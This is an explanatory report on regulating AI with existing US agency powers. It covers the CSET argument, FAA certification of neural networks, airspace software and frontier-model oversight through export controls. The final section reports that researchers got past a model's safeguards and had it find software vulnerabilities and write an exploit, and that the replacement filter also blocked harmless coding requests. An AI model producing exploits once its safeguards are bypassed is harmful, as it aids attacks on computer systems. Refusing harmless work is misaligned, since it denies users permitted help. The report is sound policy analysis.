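# Governing AI with existing agency powers: the CSET argument and its critics

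## What did the CSET report argue, and how does its method work?

Jack Corrigan, Owen J. Daniels, Lauren Kahn and Danny Hague published the policy report *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* in July 2024 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argue that US federal agencies should regulate artificial intelligence with the legal powers they already hold, and that this is the most effective way to promote safe AI "at least in the near term". They tested the idea on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), looking at AI in air traffic control and in the onboard systems of commercial aircraft. They concluded that the FAA probably needs no new powers for either use, though it will have to revise some of its procedures.

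A US agency can regulate only where a statute, a law passed by Congress, gives it the power. Through rulemaking, the agency can issue binding regulations after publishing a draft and taking public comments. It can also issue guidance, which states the agency's view and is easier to withdraw. It can require a license or certificate before a person works or a product goes into service, and it can take enforcement action against violators. An existing authority is any power that a statute already in force gives to an agency, whether or not the statute mentions AI.

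Most of these statutes don't mention AI. Congress often defines an agency's power by the thing or activity it wants regulated, without specifying the technology. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, Corrigan and Daniels give the example of the FAA, which must by law set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances. That duty applies whether or not an aircraft has AI on board.

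### A new agency or the old ones

In 2023 and 2024 US policymakers were debating two broad ways to regulate AI, one of which was to create a new regulator. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework under which an independent body would license companies that build "high-risk" or "sophisticated general purpose AI models". Such an agency could also monitor the AI industry, or review the information that developers had to submit under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. According to Corrigan and colleagues, supporters argued that a technology with so many uses needs a regulator with a broad remit, and that a single body could adjust its rules more easily as AI changed.

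The alternative was the sector-based approach, which means regulating AI by its use in each industry, through that industry's regulator, instead of as one technology. The CSET report cites Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, who testified in support of this view before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. The report also favors this approach. Federal agencies already oversee virtually every major sector of the economy, and their powers generally extend to whatever technology companies in those sectors use.

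Congress had passed neither version when CSET wrote its report. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted a series of closed-door forums on AI in 2023, which led to a white paper in May 2024.

### An earlier request for a list of powers

The idea of asking agencies what they can already do about AI is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which directed agencies with regulatory powers to review their authorities relevant to AI. The instructions came in November 2020, about 16 months late, from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews agencies' regulations. In a memo with the number M-21-06, Vought (2020), *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, gave agencies until May 17, 2021 to submit a plan. A template asked each of them for five things:

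- statutes that authorize it to regulate AI
- information it already collects about AI in the private sector
- the main uses of AI within its jurisdiction
- existing rules and processes that hold AI back
- regulatory actions it was planning or considering

Vought told agencies to avoid any action that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth", and to consider new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary.

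Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, found that only five of 41 agencies had posted a plan by late 2022, about 18 months after the deadline: the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services (HHS) and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and the US Agency for International Development. The Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent, had not posted one. They had to estimate the total of 41 because neither the order nor the memo named the agencies that had to answer.

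The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan. HHS took the exercise much more seriously and, by Lawrence and colleagues' count, listed 11 statutes that directly or indirectly let it regulate AI, more than 32 collections of AI-related information, 12 priority uses, 10 regulatory barriers and four planned actions. Corrigan and colleagues note that the statutes dealt with matters such as civil rights, education and safe industry practices, and did not specifically mention AI.

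Accounts of the response differ slightly. CSET calls HHS one of the few agencies to respond. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a survey of several other regulators' powers by the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, describes HHS as apparently the only one to answer in detail. That is defensible, although Veterans Affairs and the Environmental Protection Agency also gave some detail. The survey also says that only HHS complied at all, which the Stanford count shows to be wrong.

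Lawrence and colleagues blame the thin response on a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, along with vague instructions. The template's wording probably contributed too. The order covered authorities *relevant* to AI, but Vought's template limited the request to statutes that authorize regulations *specifically* on AI, and very few do. An agency that took the question literally could truthfully answer "None" while holding broad power over AI in its industry. HHS produced a long list only because it also counted indirect powers. The template also had no section for powers that an agency lacked, so even if all 41 agencies had filled it in, Congress would not have learned where new law was necessary.

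Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, wanted Congress to have agencies' existing powers mapped before it legislated on AI. In his 2023 article in The Hill, *Before Congress acts on AI, it should fully understand existing legislation*, he warned that without such a map, lawmakers could give two agencies overlapping duties. He recalled that in the 1980s the workplace safety and food regulators issued conflicting rules on chocolate-making equipment, which officials took five years to resolve. The CSET report also recommends the map as a guide to good legislation, but argues that agencies should start governing with it in the meantime.

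### The case for existing powers

Corrigan and colleagues' first reason for relying on existing regulators is that these agencies could start now. They expect that a new AI agency would take years to fund and staff, and longer still to gain influence in Washington, while companies across the economy are already putting AI into their operations.

The response to M-21-06 complicates this argument, because most agencies did not publish a list of their powers, let alone use them. Lawrence and colleagues also checked 45 requirements across two executive orders and one statute on AI, and could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 percent. So agencies with the power to act quickly may still be slow to act. But a new agency would also need staff and leaders, and would start with neither, so existing regulators still seem to have the advantage in the short run.

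The second reason is expertise. Officials who regulate AI in a cockpit have to understand both AI and cockpits, and the FAA already employs people who understand cockpits. The CSET report argues that it is easier to teach industry experts about one technology than to teach AI experts about every industry that will use it, though it cites no study of retraining to support this judgment. Hiring figures lend it some support. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2020 about 60 percent of new machine-learning PhDs went into industry and less than 2 percent into government, and a new AI agency would have to recruit from the same pool. The argument is strongest where the danger depends heavily on the setting, as with software that helps fly an aircraft, and weaker for a general-purpose model, which people can use for almost anything.

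Corrigan and Daniels added in their Council on Foreign Relations article that the approach is legally feasible, and they called this third reason perhaps the most important. Congress worded many regulators' powers broadly enough to cover AI, as with the FAA's duty to set safety standards. Corrigan and Daniels expect most regulators who check to find that they can already make rules for AI in their areas. This forecast is based on a single worked case and the HHS list, and it depends on how generously judges read broad wording. That became harder to predict in June 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

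Corrigan and colleagues accept that some applications, such as certain generative AI chatbots, may not fall neatly under any agency, and they do not rule out new powers to govern them. In the later article, Corrigan and Daniels go a bit further and write that some uses of AI are likely to lie outside existing powers and may require new statutes. The CSET authors also consider a central AI body compatible with sector regulators, since most of the major frameworks of the preceding year combined the two. They oppose waiting, but they set no date for the end of the "near term", which makes that part of the thesis hard to test.

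### Authorities mapping, step by step

CSET's procedure for finding out what an agency can do is authorities mapping. It matches the uses of AI in a sector to the regulator and the legal powers that cover them. The authors designed it for an informed person without deep expertise, such as a congressional aide or a policy researcher. In the aviation case it went as follows:

1. They listed industries that are likely to adopt AI and picked one sector, transportation.
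2. Within transportation they picked a subdomain, commercial aviation, because the industry already relies heavily on automation and researchers have written a great deal about the problems that more autonomy could bring.
3. They chose two uses of AI, air traffic control and onboard systems.
4. Turning to the government, they identified the department with jurisdiction over the sector, the Department of Transportation, and the agency inside it that oversees commercial aviation, the FAA.
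5. They went through the FAA's structure to find the responsible offices. For onboard systems one of these is the Aircraft Certification Service, which approves aircraft designs and certifies that finished aircraft are fit to fly.
6. They looked up the statutory powers behind each office's work. The power to certify aircraft, for instance, comes from chapter 447 of Title 49 of the US Code.
7. They compared the agency's current regulations, policies and processes with what AI would demand of them, and noted the gaps.

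The procedure also works in reverse. An adviser to the Secretary of Transportation could begin with the department's component agencies, list the uses of AI in the areas each one oversees, and then ask which powers apply. This order is natural for an official, but someone who starts from an agency's jurisdiction will find only the uses of AI within it. Finding a use that no regulator covers requires starting from the technology.

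The authors say they have probably missed powers and legal tools that an aviation specialist would know. An outsider could also read more into a broad phrase than a court would accept, which would do more damage to the thesis. The choice of case also limits how far the results generalize. The authors picked uses of AI for which there was already "precedent and a desire for federal regulation", in an industry where nobody may fly an aircraft commercially until the government has certified it. Few industries face a regulator with that much control before a product reaches the public. Finding that existing powers were too weak in aviation would therefore have seriously damaged the thesis, but finding that they appear strong enough tells us less about sectors with weaker regulators.

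### Missing powers and outdated procedures

The seventh step can reveal two kinds of gap. A missing power is one that the regulator lacks until Congress grants it in a new statute. An outdated procedure is a rule, test or practice that does not suit AI but the regulator can already change itself.

Software assurance is the process by which a developer shows a regulator that software does what it must and nothing dangerous. The FAA's version is an example of an outdated procedure because it assumes that software will give the same result every time, which makes it difficult to apply to AI. The statute doesn't require the FAA to keep that version. The Federal Election Commission seems to have faced a gap in its legal authority instead. In 2023 it declined to regulate AI because it doubted that it had jurisdiction. According to Mittelsteadt in The Hill, this surprised some 50 members of Congress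 who had believed that the commission had the power.

The CSET argument depends on this distinction. The report argues that agencies wrote most of the rules that make no sense for AI and can rewrite them, so finding many such rules doesn't show that the country needs a new AI law. It says of the FAA, for example, that being able to govern AI with existing powers does not mean that its current rules are up to the task. Agencies have no reason to wait for Congress when the gaps are mostly procedural, but the argument doesn't hold where they lack the necessary powers, which only new legislation can provide.

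The line is less clear in practice than in the definitions. An agency may have the legal power to rewrite a test but be unable to make much use of it because nobody on staff knows how to write the new one. Corrigan and colleagues acknowledge that agencies may need more money, training and people to take on AI. Agencies depend on Congress for that money.

### What agencies could do first

In *AI won't pause for the election, and AI regulation shouldn't either*, a second article written for the government technology news site FedScoop, Daniels and Corrigan gave agencies three principles for mapping and using their powers.

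The first is to learn where AI is causing harm, starting with data on incidents in which it has injured people or damaged property or infrastructure. The report gives the hypothetical example of an airline that uses AI to monitor an aircraft's systems in flight, as a human flight engineer might. The FAA could collect reports of what went wrong and use them to write safety rules for airlines with such systems. Agencies could also pool their data so that the White House or Congress would notice a problem that affects several industries. But an agency needs legal authority to make companies report incidents, so this is one of the first things a mapping exercise ought to check.

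The second principle is to train the workforce, including senior officials. Staff who know what AI does well and badly are less likely to be overly enthusiastic or alarmed about it, and better able to judge which skills the agency needs to hire. Daniels and Corrigan single out testing and evaluating AI systems as a skill likely to be in short supply.

Finally, Daniels and Corrigan advise agencies to cooperate with companies, which often know far more about the newest systems than the government does, but to avoid regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. They worry in particular that today's leading developers will use their access to push for rules that shut out competitors. They add that future progress in AI may not come from the computing-heavy methods these developers favor, so an agency that relied on those firms for advice could write rules that hold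 back a different and perhaps better approach.

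## What did the report find at the FAA, and what has the agency done since?

The FAA runs the US air traffic control system and also regulates the aircraft that use it. Corrigan and colleagues looked at one use of AI under each role.

### Powers over air traffic control

More than 14,000 FAA controllers handle over 45,000 flights a day. AI could help them by forecasting how busy a stretch of airspace will get, suggesting routes, or redrawing the sectors that divide the sky among controllers.

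Corrigan and colleagues found the relevant powers mainly in chapter 445 of Title 49 of the US Code. Section 44505 lets the FAA's administrator develop, alter, test and evaluate air traffic systems, define how they must perform, and select the ones that best serve safe and efficient navigation. Section 44506 lets the FAA develop training methods for air traffic controllers and study how computer-aided decision-making affects their workload and performance. Neither section is limited to a particular technology.

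The report concludes that these powers appear to provide a basis for governing AI in air traffic control, "with the possible addition of amendments or specific pilot projects". It doesn't specify whether these would be amendments to the statute, which only Congress could make, and its conclusion omits the caveat.

The FAA has enough power here, which is not very surprising because most of it is an operator's power over its own equipment. The harder problem is who checks the FAA. The agency typically helps develop ground equipment, such as radars and computers, and then certifies that it is safe, whereas it only certifies equipment on aircraft. Some experts see the double role as a potential conflict of interest, and Corrigan and colleagues expect it to get harder to manage with AI that combines data from many systems. They treat this as a gap in the FAA's enforcement, but the agency can't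 remove the conflict by rewriting a test, and separating the operator from the regulator would probably take an act of Congress.

The report also found that current rules don't clearly address AI models whose workings nobody can inspect, and that controllers may defer to the machine. This tendency, known as automation bias, is already a concern among people who work under heavy traffic and time pressure. A standing FAA order tells controllers to prefer automated procedures when workload, communications and equipment permit. The order could make them more likely to defer to an unreliable AI tool, though it may be good advice for conventional software.

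### Powers over aircraft and pilots

The flight management system, which handles navigation and performance from takeoff to landing, is probably the onboard system with the most room for AI. Today it follows predefined aerodynamic models, and the pilot has to step in when conditions fall outside them. AI could let the aircraft handle a wider range of conditions alone. Airbus has tested a system that diverts and lands a plane if its pilots become incapacitated, and Boeing has tested AI that helps pilots diagnose problems in flight.

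Chapter 447 gives the FAA two powers over such systems. Sections 44702, 44704 and several related ones let it certify aircraft, which gives it jurisdiction over any AI on board. Section 44703 and related sections let it license pilots and approve their training, including the programs manufacturers must develop for new aircraft. It could therefore require pilots to learn how an AI system behaves and fails before they fly with it.

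In what they called an initial assessment, Corrigan and colleagues concluded that the FAA doesn't appear to need more power over onboard AI. This finding is firmer than the one on air traffic control, because onboard AI is another organization's product and Congress has given the FAA a veto over it.

### Why a neural network strains the software rules

The weakness on the aircraft side is in software assurance. The CSET report bases its account on the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which the agency released in 2022 because Congress had ordered a plan for certifying new technologies. Developers usually satisfy the FAA by following DO-178C for airborne software and DO-278A for ground systems, both from the aviation standards body RTCA. These standards reflect traditional development, in which engineers write down requirements, write code to meet them, and test the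 code.

A neural network, by contrast, is a mathematical function with thousands or more adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets these weights by working through examples. This makes three of the FAA's expectations hard to meet.

The first is *repeatable and deterministic results*. A network that keeps training in service can't meet this, because it changes after the FAA examines it. If the developer freezes the weights, the network can give the same output for the same input every time. But a small difference in the data may still make it respond differently to two situations that look identical to a pilot, so repeatability is less reassuring than it would be with ordinary code.

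The FAA also expects *complete traceability of requirements*. Engineers break a requirement for the aircraft into requirements for each system, then for each component, and finally for the code. An examiner can then trace a piece of code back to the requirement it serves, which isn't possible for a single weight in a neural network.

*Comprehensive testing of typical input ranges* works for an airspeed sensor, which produces one number with known limits, because engineers can test the whole range and its edges. But a camera can produce a vast number of images, and nobody can list every combination of light, weather and terrain. Current practices also don't check the quality of the training data, so an examiner could miss a gap in it.

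The FAA has been working with NASA and industry to study an alternative called Overarching Properties. A developer would argue that the software has three properties, rather than document a prescribed series of steps. The properties are *intent* (the specified behavior is the behavior people want), *correctness* (the software does what the specification requires) and *innocuity* (anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm). The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI.

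### An illustration: judging a landing

Suppose a manufacturer wants to equip an airliner with a camera and a neural network trained on images of past landings. The network would show the pilot whether the plane is too high, too low or off center on its approach, but the pilot would still fly it.

1. **The power.** Section 44704 covers the aircraft's design, and the manufacturer must have the aircraft certified again with the new system. The FAA needs nothing from Congress.
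2. **The regulation.** The FAA's equipment rules require that a system perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. They don't depend on the technology, so they apply.
3. **The hazard level.** Engineers work out what could happen if the display were wrong. The answer sets a *design assurance level*, which determines how rigorous the evidence must be. There are five levels, for failures that range from catastrophic to harmless.
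4. **The ordinary software.** The code that runs the camera, the display and the network's arithmetic can largely go through the conventional process.
5. **The network.** The manufacturer freezes the weights, which takes care of repeatability. But it can't trace the weights to a requirement such as "warn the pilot when the plane is below the safe approach path". It has tested the network on thousands of landings, but can't show that these cover a wet runway at dusk with half the lights out. It must also analyze how the component could fail, and some of the failures may be impossible to identify in advance.

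The application stalls at step 5 because there is no accepted test. The manufacturer could add a conventional monitor that overrides the network when its output goes outside safe limits. The FAA is studying this approach, known as *runtime assurance*, but has asked why the backup shouldn't be the main system if it can guarantee a safe result.

### Too few experts and no agreed tests

Corrigan and colleagues examined only the FAA, but they expect two shortages to hold back regulators across the government. The first is a shortage of talent. They wrote in July 2024 that the FAA did not appear to employ the experts it would need to rewrite its procedures for AI. They based this on indirect evidence from a 2021 inspector general's report on the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX and a 2023 review of airspace safety.

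The 737 MAX is still the most troubling part of the case study. Congress allows the FAA to delegate certification tasks to outside parties, including manufacturers, and the agency has done so to make up for gaps in its workforce. Watchdogs had warned for years that it supervised these parties poorly. The MAX had new flight control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Government watchdogs and the National Transportation Safety Board found that flaws in delegation and certification had undermined the FAA's oversight of MCAS, particularly of the hazard tests. Investigators also found that pilots had not received adequate notice, training or guidance on the system.

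MCAS was conventional software, and the crashes happened even though the FAA had both powers that the onboard finding depends on, certification and pilot training. With a neural network, the agency would have to judge a manufacturer's tests of a technology its staff knew less well. Corrigan and colleagues conclude that any outsourcing of AI oversight will require a strong group of experts inside the agency.

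The second shortage is in testing and evaluation. A regulator can't set a safety threshold without an agreed way to measure whether a system meets it, and the report found no common standards for AI. The FAA was working on a certification framework with NASA, but according to the report, this work was going slowly and might duplicate efforts elsewhere in the government. The report expressed some hope that President Biden's 2023 executive order would ease both shortages, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

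### The FAA's 2024 roadmap

In July 2024, the month CSET published its report, the FAA signed its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, its plan for AI in aircraft. In it, the FAA largely agrees with CSET's diagnosis. The agency expects its existing regulations on aircraft systems to be adequate for AI that stops learning before it goes into service, but accepts that its guidance on software and complex hardware is not.

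The plan depends on a distinction between *learned* AI, which developers train and then freeze, and *learning* AI, which continues to change in operation. The FAA can examine a learned system as part of the aircraft's design and then examine each update, but a learning system has no fixed version to approve. The agency has made learning systems a lower priority and thinks they may need new regulations, for example on continuous monitoring or repeated certification. The FAA would still write those regulations under its existing authority, so this doesn't contradict the CSET finding.

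The FAA chose to introduce learned systems incrementally. Companies are to start with uses where a failure would do little harm, or with experimental aircraft and small drones, and the agency will use that experience to write criteria for riskier uses. The manufacturer in the landing example might first try its network on a drone. The FAA estimated that internationally harmonized methods for high-risk learned systems might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

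The agency had also appointed a chief scientific and technical adviser for machine learning, named on the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page as Trung T. Pham, and hired several certification specialists with AI experience. This is more expertise than the CSET report described, though probably still not much for an agency that oversees every commercial aircraft in the country.

### Is there a binding standard yet?

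The FAA still appears to have no binding standard specifically for certifying machine learning on aircraft. In the roadmap, it planned position papers on particular uses for early 2026 but set no date for broader guidance (advisory circulars) or for the industry standard it is helping to develop. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the Department of Transportation's library, recommends developing AI-specific standards and certification processes. It is dated June 2026, but the project ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so it is weak evidence of the current situation.

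None of the documents in the FAA's plan would be binding like a regulation, since advisory circulars are guidance and the industry standard would be voluntary. Today a manufacturer must follow the general rule that a system work as intended without unacceptable hazard, along with any *special conditions* the FAA sets for that project. The agency can therefore approve an AI system without a general standard, but it has to work out much of the test separately for each project, which requires the kind of expert staff that Corrigan and colleagues thought it lacked.

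### AI in airspace management

The FAA has moved much faster with AI in its own operations. Pope (2026), in *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system*, reports that in June 2026 the agency awarded a 12-year, $875 million contract to Air Space Intelligence, a small software company that beat Palantir and Thales. The FAA launched the system, called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), on September 21, starting with the three major airports that serve Washington, DC. Chemello (2026), in *Feds Begin Leaving The Skies To AI In DC*, reports that full nationwide use is expected in 2028.

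SMART combines airline schedules with data on weather, airport capacity and airspace restrictions to predict where congestion will develop. The FAA can then adjust schedules and routes before delays build up. Human controllers still keep aircraft apart. Ryan (2026) reports in *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers* that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said AI would give controllers information and would differ from the advanced general-purpose models that have caused wider concern. SMART is therefore much less dangerous than software that issues instructions to pilots, though a bad forecast could send too many flights into the same airspace.

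The FAA chose SMART's contractor and launched the system itself. The legal basis seems to be Section 44505, which gives the agency power to select air traffic systems. The agency's usual safety process for buying such systems refers to DO-278A, the ground software standard that fits machine learning poorly. But NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) does not mention who cleared SMART for safety or what tests it passed, and neither does Pope's account of the contract. An agency can buy a tool without inviting public comment, which it would have to do for a regulation. SMART thus puts the FAA in the double role that worried Corrigan and colleagues, as both the system's customer and its judge.

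In April the president of the controllers' union, Nick Daniels, welcomed the prospect of such a system and called new technology a "force multiplier", Michigan Public (2026) reported. By September the union was saying that it had played no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART, and so could not speak to its effect on the workforce. Section 44506 lets the FAA study that effect, so the agency didn't need a new power to involve controllers in the tests.

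Other critics doubt that the tool will achieve what the FAA hopes. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told NPR that he wasn't worried about the AI going rogue, but that it would do little about the shortage of thousands of controllers. Air Space Intelligence's earlier software helps dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers plan flights, but skeptics in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) question whether the technology can scale up to the whole US airspace. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was skeptical of the Washington rollout, but *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford eased some of his worries.

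On the day of the launch, a blown circuit in Philadelphia and a severed backup cable forced the FAA to pause flights in the Northeast. SMART did not cause the outage, but the outage fits the CSET report's warning that AI will not work well in air traffic control until the agency replaces its old hardware and software.

The case study also did not cover whether the FAA has the legal authority to impose SMART's results on airlines. Bedford told a Senate hearing that the FAA needs to manage traffic instead of letting airlines "simply schedule however they want". Sections 44505 and 44506 of Title 49 let the agency build and study a scheduling tool, but they don't obviously let it make airlines follow the results. Section 40103 probably gives it at least some of that authority. It lets the FAA assign the use of airspace by regulation or order, and the agency has relied on it to cap flights at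 crowded New York airports. This looks like one of the powers that Corrigan and colleagues expected a specialist to find. It strengthens their conclusion that the FAA has broad authority, but it also shows how easily a non-specialist's review can miss the power that matters most for a particular tool.

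## How far do existing powers reach in other sectors and over general-purpose AI models?

Corrigan and colleagues expect other federal regulators to be in much the same position as the FAA. Whether that is true depends on how closely other industries resemble aviation, where a single agency does most of the regulating, certifies aircraft before use, and works under a broadly worded safety statute.

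### What other sectors lack

Broad wording can give a regulator jurisdiction over an AI system, but the regulator may still have few ways to act on it.

Several agencies regulate finance, so a bank, a broker and a credit union could buy the same AI model and answer to different agencies for it. The survey by the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact covered nine federal financial bodies, including the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

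Employment and housing have no general system of approval before use. Employers can use software to rank job applicants, and landlords can use it to screen tenants, without first getting a federal certificate. If the software discriminates, federal agencies can investigate, but only after someone notices, and by then people have already been turned away. Medical devices are regulated more like aircraft, since the Food and Drug Administration must clear or approve many of them before sale.

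The statutes also differ in what they protect. In April 2023 the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and two other agencies declared that their existing powers apply to automated systems just as they do to other practices. Ten agencies made a similar pledge a year later. The pledges covered laws on matters such as civil rights, fair competition and consumer protection. These laws apply to a great deal of AI, but they don't necessarily let an agency set minimum safety standards for it, whereas the FAA can set them for aircraft engines.

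The CSET forecast is therefore plausible if it means that most regulators have some power over AI in their industries, but doubtful if it means that most can do what the FAA can.

### A wider survey of agencies

The June 2024 survey comes closest to testing the forecast about other agencies. It reviews the powers of the White House and its budget office, the Departments of Labor and Education, the housing regulators and the nine financial bodies. It makes more than 80 recommendations for using those powers on AI, which suggests that broad statutes are common outside aviation.

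The paper's list is weaker evidence than the number implies. It concentrates on places where a power matched a practical recommendation, so it can't show how often a regulator would look for a power and find none. The paper also doesn't analyze the litigation risk of each recommendation, though it calls this a necessary step before any agency acts. The Supreme Court soon limited deference to agencies in *Loper Bright*, as the paper had predicted, which made the missing analysis more important.

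The Center for American Progress still believed that AI legislation would be necessary, and hoped the survey would help Congress write it by giving a clearer picture of existing statutes.

In its chapter on the White House, the Center for American Progress names federal contracts, grants, emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act as possible tools. These matter most for general-purpose models because they don't depend on an industry having its own regulator. Each has its own limits. A contract condition, for example, binds only companies that want federal business.

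### The credit union regulator's missing power

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked financial regulators whether their existing authority is sufficient to supervise financial institutions' use of AI. Most said it is for now, according to the law firm Orrick's summary of the GAO's findings (2025). This supports the CSET forecast, although the regulators were judging their own powers.

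The GAO found that the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) is an exception. If a credit union rents an AI model from a software company to help decide who gets a loan, the NCUA can question the credit union about the model but has no authority to examine the software company. The credit union trade association America's Credit Unions notes in *Government Accountability Office Report on AI and Financial Services* that three bank regulators do have that authority over certain outside suppliers and can make them correct problems.

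The GAO first recommended that Congress grant this missing power in 2015, and Congress still hadn't acted by February 2025. The NCUA's chairman, Kyle Hauptman, was also unenthusiastic. FedScoop reported that he told the GAO the authority could reduce the quality and quantity of services that suppliers offer to credit unions.

The NCUA's guidance on the risks of relying on models is also outdated. It covers only interest rate models, and the agency last updated it in 2016. The GAO advised the NCUA to rewrite the guidance, which it can do without Congress.

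The supplier problem could easily arise elsewhere, because many businesses will buy AI rather than build it. The FAA can examine a component as part of the aircraft, whichever company made it, but a regulator with power only over the business using the AI has to rely on what the supplier is willing to disclose.

### Can existing powers control frontier models?

The supplier at the far end of this chain is often the developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model may be used to write software, answer medical questions and help a bank assess loans, so no single industry's regulator is responsible for all of it.

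In the month CSET published its report, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, asked whether the government could control such models under the laws it already had. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, they defined full oversight as the ability to do three things:

- track and license the hardware used to make frontier systems
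- track and license the creation of those systems
- license their release to others

Their short answer was "no". They thought that a comprehensive regime would probably need substantial new legislation, and that a president generally shouldn't create a licensing system this important without Congress. They then looked for powers that could supply parts of it, and discussed them in order of likely usefulness. Their five most promising candidates were these:

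| Existing power | What it allows | Their estimate of its use for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Collecting information from industry, putting certain contracts first, allocating resources and offering subsidies for national defense | Already in use for information; further use reasonably likely |
| Export Administration Regulations | Requiring a license for some exports, including software and data | Already in use; further use likely |
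| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Broad sanctions on people and companies during an economic emergency | Already in use; further use possible |
| Federal funding conditions | Requiring compliance with certain rules in return for contracts and perhaps grants | Reasonably likely |
| FTC consumer protection powers | Acting against unfair and deceptive practices, and studying an industry | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |

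Further down, they list more speculative options, such as a 1934 communications law that might let the president shut down computers in a national emergency. They deliberately included doubtful powers. In the table, they estimated whether the government would use a power, but not whether it would win in court, because that would depend too much on the details.

### Information demands under the Defense Production Act

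Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to help the government steer industry toward military needs, and has repeatedly widened its definition of national defense. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used it to get information from AI developers. The path from the statute to the companies had four steps:

1. Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" in order to administer or enforce the Act.
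2. A 2012 executive order passed this power to the Department of Commerce.
3. Biden told Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing certain powerful models, or intended to. They had to cover training, security, possession of the model's weights, and the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.
4. By late January 2024 Commerce said it had begun to require the reports. It had published no proposed rule and few details by the time Bullock and colleagues wrote in July.

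Biden's order didn't name section 705. Bullock and colleagues inferred that it was the main basis from the order's wording and from officials' remarks.

Researchers at the Mercatus Center argued that this stretched the Act beyond its text and history, because demands for test results have little to do with producing or stockpiling goods. Bullock and colleagues considered a similar objection, that the Act is about production and not restriction, and found it legally dubious. Commerce has long used section 705 to survey industries that matter for defense, and it assessed the AI sector in 1994. Still, an industry survey demands less than continuing reports on each company's most advanced models, so a court challenge would have had some chance of success.

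The power is also narrow. Under section 705, Commerce could have learned that a model had failed a test for dangerous capabilities, but the section alone wouldn't have let Commerce stop the company from releasing the model. Under the three-part definition, the power could help with tracking but not with licensing.

The reporting requirement was also easy to undo. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that a second order that week set up a process for removing actions that agencies had taken under Biden's. The Act was due to expire in September 2025, but at least part of it appears to be in force, because Trump was still reassigning powers under it a year later in the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 705 may still have lapsed, since Congress can keep some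 parts of the Act and let others expire.

### Restricting a model at the source

By 2025, some legal analysts were arguing that agencies could regulate uses of AI, but that none could restrict the training or release of a frontier model. On this view, the FAA can keep a model out of a cockpit and a bank regulator can object to its use in lending, but neither can restrict the model's developer. This matters because some dangers arise outside regulated industries. For example, someone could use a model to break into computers without seeking any agency's approval.

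Export controls were the most obvious challenge to this argument. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that extended these controls to the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

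A little over a year later, the Trump administration used export controls on AI models itself.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

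Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that the government first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement applied worldwide, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

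Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would comply but disagreed with the decision. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities, and that recalling a model over such a narrow flaw would, if applied as a general standard, essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute.

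On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government faster reports of serious problems and early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

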